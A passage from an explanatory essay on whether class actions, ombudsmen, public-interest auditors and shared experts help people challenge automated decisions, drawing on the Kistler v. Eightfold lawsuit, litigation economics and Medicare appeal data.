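# Can collective bodies help people challenge the AI systems of powerful organisations?

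## What challenging an automated decision requires

Companies and public bodies use automated systems, many of which now rely on artificial intelligence (AI), to make or shape decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment, and whom to investigate for fraud. An organisation that uses a system in this way is its *deployer*. Affected people may want the deployer to explain a decision, correct it, pay compensation for it or stop using the system, and making any of these demands is *contestation*. The deployer usually has more money, data, lawyers and technical staff than the person making the demand. A *pooled body* is any organisation or procedure that lets many affected people share the costs, evidence or skills needed for a challenge, which might narrow that gap.

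In December 2025 Erin Kistler, a product manager with a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience, applied for two senior product jobs at the payments company PayPal. The application link contained the address of another firm, Eightfold AI, which sells software that scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. Kistler didn't get an interview. In January 2026 she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, alleging that it compiled reports on applicants without the disclosures that consumer-reporting law requires. Their complaint, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc.* (2026), gives only their side, and Eightfold disputes the claims (Fortune, 2026). PayPal deployed the software and Eightfold supplied it, so two companies hold the information that Kistler lacks.

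A challenge like hers has six stages: noticing the harm, getting the records, analysing them, reaching a forum, winning a remedy, and having it carried out. The stages do not always come in that order. In an American court, for instance, a claimant often has to file a case before seeing most of the evidence.

### From rejection to remedy

A rejection email rarely mentions a score. Kistler had a web address as a clue, but many applicants would not know that Eightfold exists. Hakkarainen (2021), in *Naming something collective does not make it so*, attributes the difficulty to distance, because an interface hides the analysis from the people it sorts, and the software may sort them by combinations of traits that no one would recognise as a group. In a Finnish case that Hakkarainen describes, a credit-scoring system refused a man a loan based on a combination of features that included his gender,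 age and place of residence. A tribunal found unlawful discrimination, but someone in that position cannot point to a single trait as the reason for the refusal.

Some harms are invisible in any individual case. One is what American law calls *disparate impact*, where a practice that is neutral on its face puts a protected group at a marked disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The evidence is a difference in rates between groups, which a rejected job applicant can't see from their own result, but the deployer or its supplier can see everybody's results. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reported that more than one in four applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results were uneven enough to trigger federal discrimination scrutiny.

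Notice laws help a little. According to Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, since January 2026 Illinois employers have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, although the state withdrew its draft rules on what the notice should contain. Applicants can learn from such a notice that software played a part in the decision, but not whether it made a mistake.

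Once Kistler suspects a problem, she needs her score, the data behind it and some account of how PayPal used it. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers material from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub and infers traits such as attitudes and intelligence. In American Banker's *Lawsuit calls out AI hiring practices that many banks use*, an Eightfold spokesman said that candidates can view and correct the résumé information in the system. Rachel Dempsey, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, replied that her clients never had that chance. Even if the spokesman is right, access to résumé information would not show candidates their scores or the comparisons with other candidates that produced them.

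European law gives some people a right to an explanation without having to sue. In the United States the main tool is *discovery*, the court-ordered exchange of documents and answers before trial. A company can resist by arguing that the material is a *trade secret*, meaning legally protected, commercially valuable information that it keeps confidential. Judges can order disclosure anyway, often on condition that only certain people see the material, but the claimant has to pay lawyers to argue for it. Lawyers' confidentiality is another obstacle. In a suit against the software company Workday, a judge denied the plaintiffs access to bias-testing data that Workday's lawyers had curated, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

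By the plaintiffs' account, which draws on a post by an Eightfold engineer, the software compares the skills and job titles in a candidate's profile with those the employer wants, and compares the candidate with people who have done well in the job. It combines these features into a prediction based on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and positions. Kistler has worked on AI products and could follow this better than most applicants. But even if she obtained everything she asked for, her file would contain only her own data. To show that the system treats a group unfairly, she would need data on thousands of other applicants and someone who can do the statistics.

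*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) argues that a harmed person's lawyer, like the person, may be unable to audit a system or make sense of the raw results. It cites research on American public defenders who had performance evaluations of forensic software but still struggled to build a case, partly because it was hard to learn how developers had made the software and how investigators used it.

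A forum is any place that can decide the dispute, such as a court, a tribunal, an ombudsman or the deployer's own appeals desk. Courts hear only claimants with *standing*, which broadly means that the defendant caused them a personal and concrete injury that the court can remedy. In American federal courts, showing that the defendant broke a rule is not always enough, so people who cannot see how a score affected their application start at a disadvantage.

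The other barrier is money. Kistler and Bhaumik rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 statute on firms that compile reports about people. It sets damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation where the claimant does not prove a larger loss, and a court can add punitive damages. A similar California law allows the greater of the actual loss or $10,000, plus legal fees. At the federal rate, one person's claim would pay for very little of a lawyer's or statistician's time.

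It is also uncertain whether the 1970 statute covers hiring scores. According to Built In, the federal consumer bureau said in 2024 that it did, but rescinded that guidance in 2025. The case had moved from a California court to a federal one by April 2026, according to Akin (2026), and in late summer Epstein Becker Green still described it as a test of whether the statute applies.

A successful claim can also lead to different remedies. Correcting Kistler's file would do little for her if PayPal had already filled both jobs. Damages would compensate her but could leave the software as it was, and a deployer may find it cheaper to pay one claimant than to change a system it uses on everybody. To change the system, a claimant usually needs an *injunction*, a court order to do something or stop doing it.

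Somebody must then check that the deployer obeys. The applicant cannot inspect the software, so has to rely on what the company says. The plaintiffs also interpret Eightfold's privacy policy as letting it keep applicants' data and reuse it for other positions. If they are right, a correction at PayPal would not be enough, because the same error could affect Kistler's application to another employer that uses Eightfold.

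### What affected people and experts ask for

Two interview studies suggest which of these obstacles people expect to need help with. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Each read a fictional letter in which their city accused them of an illegal holiday rental, mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and disclosed that an AI system had played a part. The researchers then showed them an information sheet about the system, modelled on one that Amsterdam had proposed but not put into use.

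All the interviewees first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. The sheet listed features with weights, such as +3.87 for the street code. One participant responded, "Don't give me these numbers," and wanted to know which rule the city thought they had broken. People who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked, because they did not see what they could do with the information. Those who saw a use for details of the model and its development had already worked on fairness in AI. Disclosure alone therefore seems to help mainly people with relevant expertise, who need help least.

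Many participants asked for a third party with both legal and technical knowledge, in one person's words "someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system." This person could ask questions on their behalf and might know of similar cases. Most participants would have dealt with their own case alone first. Challenging the system itself seemed more feasible for a group, partly because its members could compare wrongly flagged cases and look for a pattern in the errors.

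Some of the participants' comments give reasons to doubt contestation as a solution. Participants agreed that correcting the system's mistakes should not be their job, and one wanted the city's employees to challenge the output before any letter went out. Another pointed out that a city may outsource its software. An outside company would then have to fix the fault, and the citizen might not know that this company exists. Kistler's position is similar.

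All the interviewees had at least a bachelor's degree, so the study probably understates how much help a less educated group would need. It may also overstate how many people would act, because the accusation was hypothetical and a few participants admitted they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview.

In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to 14 experts on AI regulation and design. The experts sorted cards that named ways of explaining or contesting decisions, then discussed a French welfare-fraud algorithm from the viewpoint of a fictional claimant it had flagged. They distinguished individual from collective challenges, and court cases from other channels such as mediation and ombudsmen. One said that people cannot exercise a right to contest "properly without assistance." The experts also thought that individual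 complaints do little to change a system, and that class actions suit patterns of decisions better but are underexplored in European law. One worried that an agency that handled contestation properly would be overwhelmed with requests.

The two studies agree that people need help from others, but they are not fully independent, since Mireia Yurrita and Kars Alfrink worked on both. No participant in either study contested a real decision. The interviews are decent evidence of what people expect to need, but not that a collective body would provide it.

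### Four ways to pool

The most familiar form is the group lawsuit. In a *class action*, a few named people sue for everyone in the same position, as Kistler and Bhaumik are trying to do. In a *representative action*, an approved organisation brings the claim for a group of consumers or data subjects (people whose personal data someone holds or uses). A class action generally needs *certification*, a court's permission to proceed on behalf of the group, which judges grant only if the members' claims have enough in common. An *opt-in* action covers only people who sign up, while an *opt-out* action covers everyone in the group except those who leave, including people who never noticed that anything had happened to them. Group lawsuits should help mainly with reaching a forum, because the members share the cost, and with getting records and winning a remedy, because a court can order both.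 A large enough claim can also pay for analysis.

An *ombudsman* or *dispute body* is an independent office that looks into complaints outside the courts, usually at little or no cost to the complainant. It should give people easier access to a forum and a quicker remedy. Some of these bodies can demand records from the deployer, and one that handles many complaints about the same system may spot a fault that no single complainant could. Some can issue binding decisions, while others can only make recommendations.

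*Public-interest auditors* are journalists, researchers or campaign groups that test a system without taking the deployer's money. They help with noticing and analysing, and can find a disparity before any affected person suspects one, but they cannot order anyone to fix it. A *shared technical expert* is a specialist whose work many claimants or their lawyers use, so that each does not have to pay separately for the same analysis. The expert mainly helps with analysis, but can do much less without the records. They can also help a lawyer work out which records to request.

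None of the four exists mainly to make sure a deployer carries out a remedy. A court can supervise its own order, an ombudsman can follow up and an auditor can rerun the test, but for each this is an extra task after the main work.

Hakkarainen doubts that existing group procedures are adequate to the problem. They start from groups that the law already recognises, while an algorithm creates new groups whose members may not know that they belong together. She would put more weight on collective oversight before a system does harm. Her objection is strongest at the noticing stage, particularly for lawsuits. It is weaker for auditors, who can look for the group in the data.

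A collective body is unlikely to match a large deployer's budget, but it can still offset that disadvantage at a particular stage of a challenge. It does so if more of the people who use it learn of the harm, obtain usable records, get a hearing or receive what the deployer owes them than would have done alone. A gain at one stage may still achieve nothing if the next stage fails, as when an audit exposes a bias that no one has the power to correct. It is also hard to compare these results fairly with those of people acting alone, because lawyers and campaign groups tend to choose stronger cases, some of which might have succeeded without them.

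## Why pooling should help, and where theory predicts it fails

Legal scholars have long asked why large organisations do well in court. One explanation is that they have more experience of litigation. Another is that it pays them to spend more on each argument. Both explanations suggest that pooling should help claimants, and also how it can go wrong.

### Repeat players and one-shot claimants

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter (1974) classified litigants by how often they litigate. A *repeat player*, such as an insurance company, fights many similar cases, has little at stake in each and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A *one-shot claimant*, such as someone injured in a car crash, litigates once. Their claim is often so large that losing would be a disaster, or so small that pursuing it costs more than it is worth. Galanter treated these types as the ends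 of a scale and called the argument speculative.

A repeat player has advantages before any dispute begins, because it writes the standard contract and decides what records to keep. It can spread the cost of specialists over many cases, and its staff get to know court officials. In a small claims court that Galanter cites, the clerk scheduled cases to suit the most frequent users, came to know them well and tended to be more receptive to a creditor's story than to a debtor's. A repeat player can also take risks that a one-shot claimant can't, because losing one case matters little if its average result is good.

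A company that expects more lawsuits can also try to shape the rules by settling the cases likely to set a bad precedent and fighting the ones it expects to win. A claimant who needs the money has little reason to refuse a good offer for the sake of future claimants. Galanter argued that precedents should therefore come to favour repeat players over time, even if every judge is impartial.

Galanter's main remedy was to organise one-shot claimants into something like a repeat player. Examples included tenants' unions, associations that collect royalties for many composers, and civil rights groups that choose test cases. A class action can achieve part of this without a permanent organisation, because it raises the stakes so much that the defendant can no longer treat the case as one gamble among many.

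Galanter expected better rules alone to help less than organising would. After tenants in Detroit gained new defences against eviction, a study he cites found that they used these defences in only 3% of cases, and landlords got everything they asked for in 97%. An organised group can monitor whether anyone applies a new rule, which few individual tenants have the means to do.

### Who wins in court

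Most later research tested a narrower claim, that stronger parties win more often. *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead* (Wheeler and colleagues, 1987) examined state supreme court decisions in 16 states from 1870 to 1970. A later study of federal appeals courts, *Do the Haves Come Out Ahead Over Time*, reports that stronger parties in those state decisions had an average advantage of 5%. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (Farole, 1999) reviewed research that generally found that governments did better than businesses and businesses better than individuals.

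Better lawyers explain part of this. *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Szmer, Songer and colleagues, 2016) combined statistics with interviews with more than 60 federal appeals judges. It found that repeat players hire better lawyers and that these lawyers independently add to their success. That is encouraging for pooling, because a group of claimants can hire a better lawyer much more easily than it can gain a government's standing with the courts.

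Other results fit the theory less well. In *Party Capability versus Court Preference*, Chen, Huang and Lin found that higher-status parties in Taiwan's Supreme Court had stronger lawyers and won more often, but that the court's discretion over which appeals to hear was also important. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* found that litigants with greater resources had no consistent advantage across 36 years of United States Supreme Court decisions. The justices' changing ideology seems to have mattered more.

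None of these figures is a good estimate of how much pooling would help. Studies of judgments leave out people who never sued and cases that settled, and Galanter expected repeat players to settle when they feared an unfavourable ruling. *A Classic at 25*, a reassessment of Galanter's essay, argues that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do so well in social life. That seems right for a deployer that few people ever challenge.

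Resources may also matter mainly because they help people get evidence. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) reports on 121 resolved disputes about algorithms. Claimants with few resources succeeded in 17 of the 23 cases where they obtained at least some of the evidence, but in one of the nine where they obtained none. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, so access to evidence probably does not explain the whole difference.

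### One defence against many claims

*Mass Tort Class Actions* (Rosenberg, 2000) identifies an advantage that defendants have regardless of experience. When thousands of people bring claims that depend on the same question, such as whether a product is dangerous, the defendant can prepare one answer and use it against all of them, as if the claims were already a class action. Claimants who sue separately must each build the same case, and it makes sense for each to spend only in proportion to their own claim. Even a wealthy claimant has no financial reason to spend $10,000 to recover $500.

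Rosenberg and Spier (2014), in *Incentives to Invest in Litigation and the Superiority of the Class Action*, modelled this argument mathematically. In their main example, two people each claim $180 from the same defendant. If they sue separately, each does best by spending $40, while the defendant spends $80 on a defence that it uses against both. The two sides spend the same in total, but the claimants duplicate each other's work, and each has only a one-in-three chance of winning.

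In the model, the claimants' chance of winning stays at one in three even if they share all their work for free. Each cuts its spending to $20, because neither counts the benefit to the other. If one did spend $40, the other would do best to spend nothing. The claimants reach an even chance only when a single decision-maker controls spending on both claims, in which case each side spends $90.

This is a form of *free riding*, taking the benefit of a joint effort without contributing to it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that it makes large groups harder to organise than small ones. Large groups usually need to compel their members to contribute, or offer a private benefit to those who do. Galanter, who drew on Olson, noted that a group already organised for another purpose can sometimes act for people who are not organised, as when a trade union lobbies for consumers.

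An opt-out class action limits free riding because the lawyer's fee comes out of the joint award. But as Rosenberg and Spier point out, members who leave may be able to use the class's evidence in their own lawsuits without paying for it, and the class could break up if enough of them did so. Rosenberg (2002), in *Mandatory-Litigation Class Action*, would not let members leave, which protects the common effort but takes away each person's right to sue independently.

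Rosenberg and Spier also tested other ways to help people who sue alone. Doubling the damages makes both sides spend twice as much, so the odds of winning stay the same. If a losing defendant instead has to repay up to $40 of each claimant's legal costs, the defendant has more to lose and spends $93. A claimant's chance of winning therefore falls to 30%, but their expected net gain rises from $20 to $26.

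The odds matter even if no case goes to trial, because people settle with the likely result in mind. With equal bargaining power, Rosenberg and Spier's claimants would settle for about $60 each if they sued separately and $90 each as a class. The prospect of a class action could also prevent harm. Suppose $150 of precautions would avert both losses, which total $360. A defendant that anticipates separate lawsuits expects to pay $120 in damages, so it saves money by doing nothing. If it anticipates a class action, it expects to pay $180, so the precautions are worth taking.

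### The contest model

The general version of the model needs only two stakes. Let *V1* be what the claimant's side stands to gain and *V2* what the deployer stands to lose. The claimant spends *x* on the case, the deployer spends *y*, and the claimant's chance of winning is

x / (x + y).

Each side keeps spending until another dollar improves its expected result by exactly one dollar. For the claimant this happens when V1·y/(x + y)² = 1, and for the deployer when V2·x/(x + y)² = 1. Together the two conditions imply that x/y = V1/V2, so each side spends in proportion to its stake. The claimant's chance of winning is therefore

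V1 / (V1 + V2).

The claimant spends V1²·V2/(V1 + V2)². Subtracting this from the expected award leaves an expected net gain of

V1³ / (V1 + V2)².

The stake is cubed in the last formula because a larger stake makes the prize bigger, raises the chance of winning it and justifies more spending. Doubling the claimant's stake makes the expected gain almost eight times as large when that stake is small compared with the deployer's. If *N* people with equal claims sue separately and the deployer uses one defence against them all, V2 is *N* times V1 and each person's chance of winning is 1/(1 + N), or about 1% for Rosenberg and Spier's 100 claimants.

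These results depend on strong assumptions. Both sides must know the stakes, care only about the average outcome in money, and choose their spending without seeing the other's choice. A dollar must be equally effective on either side, the case must go to trial, and the lawyer must want what the client wants. The formula also leaves out the merits, so if both sides spend the same amount, a person wins half the time whether their case is excellent or poor. Rosenberg and Spier allow for this by shrinking the stake of a weak claim, for example treating a 10% chance of $1,800 as a claim worth $180. The model is therefore better for comparing ways of organising claimants than for predicting how often they will win.

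Separate claimants do worse if the defendant can commit its spending first. In the two-person example, if the defendant commits $180 to its defence before the claimants spend anything, their best choice is to give up. The defendant's total cost is then $180, compared with $200 in damages and legal costs if everyone chooses at once. The defendant would not benefit from using this tactic against a class, because the class would spend less but would not give up.

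### A worked example

Suppose a faulty automated system costs 10,000 people $500 each. Suppose also that losing to any one of them would cost the deployer the full $5 million, because the others could rely on the ruling. The formulas give these results for a person who sues alone, a pool that acts as one claimant, and a lawyer who pays all the costs in return for 30% of any award.

| | Stake | Claimant side spends | Deployer spends | Chance of winning | Expected net gain |
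|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | $500 | 5 cents | $500 | 0.01% | Almost nothing |
| Full pool | $5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million | 50% | $1.25 million |
| Lawyer on a 30% fee | $1.5 million | $266,000 | $888,000 | 23% | $80,000 |

In practice, nobody would file a lawsuit with a budget of five cents. The deployer can make the claim worthless by spending only about $500, so it may never have to show how strong its full defence would be. The full pool's expected gain is $125 per person after costs.

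Even the full pool has an equal chance of winning only because its members stand to gain exactly what the deployer stands to lose. Deployers often have more at stake. If losing would also force the deployer to give up a system worth another $5 million to it, its stake would be $10 million and the pool's chance would fall to one in three. This fits Galanter's point that repeat players care about the rule as well as the award.

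The lawyer is a more realistic case than the full pool, since few groups of strangers could raise $1.25 million. But the lawyer receives less than a third of what the deployer stands to lose, so spends less than a third as much. Suppose the case also needs $200,000 of expert work, such as rebuilding the system's decisions from its records, on top of the spending in the table. The lawyer would then expect to lose about $120,000 and would refuse the case, even though 10,000 people had lost $5 million between them.

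Sharing the expert can reverse that decision. If lawyers in three similar cases against three unrelated deployers can all use the same analysis, each pays about $67,000 and expects to gain about $13,000. With ten cases, each lawyer pays $20,000 and expects to gain about $60,000.

Sharing an expert works less well if the three deployers bought their software from the same supplier and the supplier pays for a common defence, because it then has $15 million at stake. A lawyer with one of the three cases has a 9% chance of winning and expects to gain only about $12,000 before paying for the expert, which is much less than a third of the expert's bill. Adding more separate cases does not help, because the supplier's stake grows with each one. If one lawyer ran all three cases together, the chance of winning would return to 23% and the expected gain would be about $40,000 after paying the expert.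 Claimants facing a common supplier therefore need to share control of their cases as well as an expert.

### Lawyers who settle too cheaply

The argument for the full pool depends on whoever runs the case wanting what the pool's members want. Economists use the term *agency costs* for the losses that arise when someone acts for others but has different interests. A lawyer on a percentage fee bears the whole cost of further work but receives only part of the benefit, so may accept a poor settlement offer to avoid the work.

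In the example, the lawyer expects to gain about $80,000 by going to trial. A settlement of just over $266,000 before any work begins would bring the lawyer the same amount in fees without the risk. Members would receive less than $19 each after the fee, compared with an average of about $81 at trial. Any settlement between $266,000 and about $1.15 million gives the lawyer more than a trial would, but leaves members with less. The deployer would be willing to offer a sum in that range because it expects a trial to cost it about $2 million.

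Lawyers who deal with each other regularly may have further reasons to agree. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) compares eviction cases in Philadelphia by how often the two opposing lawyers had met in earlier cases. Where they had met at least six times, 72.1% of cases ended in an agreed judgment, compared with 52.9% where they had never met. Defaults were rarer (9.7% against 17.9%), which is good for tenants, but eviction writs (court orders to remove a tenant) reached the service stage more often (26.3% against 17.8%). Lawyers who meet often may handle different kinds of cases, so these figures do not show that familiarity caused the evictions.

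Judges usually have to approve the settlement and the fee as a safeguard, but they often know too little about the case to tell whether an offer is low. Rosenberg and Spier prefer to change how courts pay lawyers, for instance by reimbursing reasonable expenses separately. A higher percentage fee can also help members. In the worked example, they do best at trial when the fee is about 41%, because the lawyer's extra spending raises their average payment from $81 to $86. Rosenberg and Spier also cite a more radical proposal to give the lawyer the entire award when claims are too small to bring alone. This would put full pressure on the deployer but leave the people it harmed with nothing.

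As Rosenberg and Spier point out, lawyers can also sell out individual clients, but a person with their own lawyer can at least turn down an offer. A member of a group of 10,000 has so little at stake that even reading the settlement papers may not be worth the time.

### Members whose claims differ

Pooling helps with the questions that members have in common. In Erin Kistler's case against Eightfold, all applicants share the question of whether the 1970 consumer-reporting statute covers hiring scores. But whether a low score was the reason someone missed out on a job differs between applicants, because some would have lost to a better candidate anyway. Members may also want different things. One may still hope for a job with the employer, while another wants compensation and a third wants the software withdrawn.

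Galanter noticed that organising people can recreate the original inequality inside the group. For example, a union official handles grievances every week, while a worker may have only one, so the official becomes the repeat player. An organisation that prefers a broad precedent to a quick payment may serve future claimants at the expense of the present one.

The standard reply is to pool only the common questions. Rosenberg and Spier argue that an even contest depends on central control of the claimants' spending, not on one trial for everybody. A court could decide the shared question once and leave individual losses for later, or try a sample of claims to estimate the total. One lawyer could also run the common case across thousands of separate hearings. These methods work best when the shared question is the expensive one, which is likely if the dispute is about how a system works. They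 save much less if each of 10,000 applicants must then prove they deserved the job.

### Bodies that grow close to the organisations they oversee

A permanent ombudsman or regulator has experience that people who bring a single claim lack. But it also deals repeatedly with the same deployers, while most complainants appear only once. This can lead to *capture*, where the body comes to serve the organisations it oversees. Capture can happen without corruption, because staff may depend on a company for information or come to understand its difficulties better than those of a complainant they have just met.

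Galanter gives the example of parking regulation near a pier, which gradually came to favour the shipping companies and dock workers who were always there over visitors who came once. In another example, the head of Arizona's consumer protection division began to investigate hospital prices. The state's attorney general then learned that many prominent people sat on hospital boards, and told a newspaper that he could not imagine having to sue a hospital. Public enforcers also have more work than they can do, so they tend to wait for individual complaints instead of looking for patterns.

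A body can also become passive without favouring anyone. California's Industrial Accident Commission once told injured workers about their rights, filed their applications and checked their medical records. Galanter thought that such active help was unstable in the United States, and that agencies tended to become more like passive courts over time. A passive body is of little use to people who don't know that an algorithm has harmed them.

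The usual protections are secure funding that deployers do not control, published decisions and a right to go to court instead. It also helps if someone on the claimants' side keeps coming back. Galanter quotes a women's movement lobbyist who told officials, "The most threatening thing I can say is that we'll be back." A consumer group or trade union can do this, although it too may in time become comfortable with the deployer. Galanter expected organised sides that deal with each other regularly to settle more disputes in private, where outsiders are less able to see whether the terms are fair.

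### Weak claims and cheap filing

Costs keep out bad claims as well as good ones. Suppose the claims in the worked example were only a tenth as strong, and so worth a tenth as much to each side. The lawyer's expected gain before paying the expert would be about $8,000. Such a claim would not be worth bringing if three cases shared the expert, but it would be if 26 did. An arrangement that makes expert work cheap enough for every good case will therefore let in some poor ones. The same applies to a free dispute body, where a complainant risks only time.

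Critics of class actions worry more about how much a defendant could lose. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, describes "bet-your-company" lawsuits, in which a defendant with a strong case might still settle because an unlikely defeat could ruin it. Galanter saw this pressure as part of what makes class actions useful, since it stops a repeat player from risking a loss in some cases to gain over many. The disagreement is partly about how often the claims are sound. It also depends on the defendant's size, because a $5 million claim could destroy a start-up but would hardly trouble a large payments company.

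Rosenberg and Spier's model cannot resolve this, because it assumes that the defendant cares only about the average outcome. Under that assumption, a weak claim has a low value and attracts little spending, even in a class action. For defendants that fear ruin, they suggest sampling, in which a court tries a number of claims separately and bases the total award on the average, so that the defendant does not face a single all-or-nothing verdict. They also note that a company facing many similar claims can resist people who sue only to be paid to go away, since it can spread the cost of one good defence over all the claims.

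Many small claims can put pressure on a public body too. Galanter quotes a lawyer from Mobilization for Youth, a New York anti-poverty programme, who found that the welfare department could pay off one claimant and keep its policy, but that a thousand cases forced it to change its practice. The same tactic would work with a thousand weak complaints if each took as long to answer as a strong one. A dispute body can reduce that risk by rejecting hopeless complaints early. That is harder when the complaint is about an algorithm, because a person with a good claim may have no evidence until the deployer releases its records.

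## People who appeal alone, and trials of giving them a lawyer

Most people who contest a decision first appeal to the organisation that made it. Some of the best records of such appeals come from Medicare Advantage, a programme in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover for older and disabled Americans. The insurers require *prior authorisation* (approval before the care is given) for many services, and they may use AI to review the requests.

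According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of the appeals. The share appealed was 7.5% in 2019 and 11.7% in 2023. Some of these patients had help from a doctor's office, which can appeal for them. The insurers' reports do not separate decisions made with AI from the rest.

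The overturn rate for 2025 was 67%, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Appeals did not necessarily become less successful, because the 2025 figure covers only the six largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by the number of people enrolled, not the number of appeals. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so there is no 2025 figure for the share of denials appealed.

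Online platforms handle far more appeals. The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove their content, make it less visible or suspend their account. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems over two years, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them. Users can also go to outside dispute bodies, but these reviewed only about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

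The Commission presents the reversals as a success for users' rights, and they were a success for the people who got their posts or accounts back. But the platforms withdrew these almost 50 million decisions only because someone complained.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

About four out of five appeals against Medicare Advantage denials succeeded in 2024, but these successful appeals amounted to only about 9% of all denials. Based on these figures, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, to about 98%, if every one of them was a mistake.

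People who appeal are not a random sample. Those with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the overturn rate higher than the true error rate. But people who are very ill or have nobody to help them may not appeal even a clear mistake. KFF's figures, which also include traditional Medicare (the part the government runs directly), do not provide a simple rule for correcting the bias.

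| | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, Kaiser only, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% |
| Traditional Medicare, some outpatient services, 2022 | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, non-emergency ambulances, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% |

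If only people with the best cases appealed, appeals should succeed most often where they are rarest. Medical equipment fits this pattern within traditional Medicare. But Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest success rate of the Medicare Advantage insurers that KFF compared.

A successful appeal does not always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. An insurer that reviews its own work may also uphold a bad denial. Anyone trying to prove that an algorithm is unreliable, as in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth over denials of care, would therefore also want an independent check of some decisions that nobody appealed, but a single patient has no access to those.

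The overturn rate may also depend on what happens after the first appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review. Insurers in these two programmes overturned 47% and 43% of appealed denials respectively in 2025. The health department's inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may consider the first appeal more carefully because an outside review could follow. If so, an independent body can help people whose cases never reach it. The comparison is only suggestive because the three programmes cover people with different medical needs.

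### Why people do not appeal

People may not know that a decision has been made against them, for example when a platform quietly makes their posts less visible. Even those who do know, such as a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation, may not understand the decision well enough to object. In earlier KFF research, a quarter of insured adults had difficulty with terms that their insurer used. An appeal also takes time and effort, which may not be worthwhile for a small loss.

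*Fighting in the Dark*, an article by Kayser-Bril for the campaign and research group AlgorithmWatch, describes other reasons. French welfare recipients have a legal right to ask for details of the algorithms that affect them, but several said they would not use it, for fear that the agency would investigate them more closely. The officials who handle these requests also oversee the payment of benefits. One case worker's only advice to people who had trouble with the system was that they could do nothing because it was the algorithm's fault.

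Others complained without success. In 2018 Facebook removed posts and then a page belonging to a Polish charity that advises young people on reducing the risks of drug use, apparently because its system mistook the advice for drug dealing. The charity used the button for contesting the decision but never reached a person who could understand the difference between the two. Questions from the public fell from several a day to very few. When the charity sued, few other organisations supported it openly, and a member of its board thought they were afraid of angering Facebook.

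A French engineer spent years trying to alert two public authorities to recruitment software that could share lists of blocked applicants, and received only an acknowledgement. Anastasia Dedyukhina, a public speaker who knows privacy law fairly well, had more success with a complaint about face recognition at a conference in Barcelona. But she needed help from a friend who specialised in AI regulation, and the Spanish data protection authority took two years to impose a fine of €200,000.

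Some people also feel unqualified to object. Soizic Pénicaud, a digital rights researcher, found that many people in France saw the welfare algorithm as a technical matter they could not understand. Pénicaud and several organisations eventually obtained the details of the algorithm through freedom of information requests, so no claimant had to risk drawing the agency's attention by asking for them. A group can protect people in this way even when it adds little legal skill.

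The article draws mainly on people who took action, and its examples come from campaigners and their contacts. It is good evidence that fear and discouragement stop some people, but it cannot show how many, and it doesn't show whether those people had good claims.

### What happened when chance decided who got a lawyer

If people fail because they lack expertise, giving them a lawyer should help. Comparing people who have lawyers with people who don't is a poor test of this, because lawyers choose promising clients and people who find a lawyer tend to be more persistent. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) reviewed dozens of such comparisons and concluded that almost none were trustworthy. A randomised trial avoids the problem by choosing at random who is offered a lawyer, so the two groups are otherwise similar on average.

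These trials are relevant to pooling because a legal aid office lets many people share the same lawyers. But each client still has a separate case, with only their own evidence and their own money or home at stake. The trials therefore test the effect of sharing legal skill, but not of combining claims.

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) studied New York City's Housing Court, where an earlier survey had found that 98% of landlords and 12% of tenants had lawyers. In 1993 and 1994, a paralegal approached tenants waiting in line in Manhattan to answer claims for unpaid rent. A legal aid lawyer checked that each tenant was poor enough to qualify, faced eviction and could benefit from help. The lawyer then opened a numbered envelope to find out whether the tenant would be offered a volunteer lawyer or go back to the same place in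 the line. The study covered 268 cases, half in each group.

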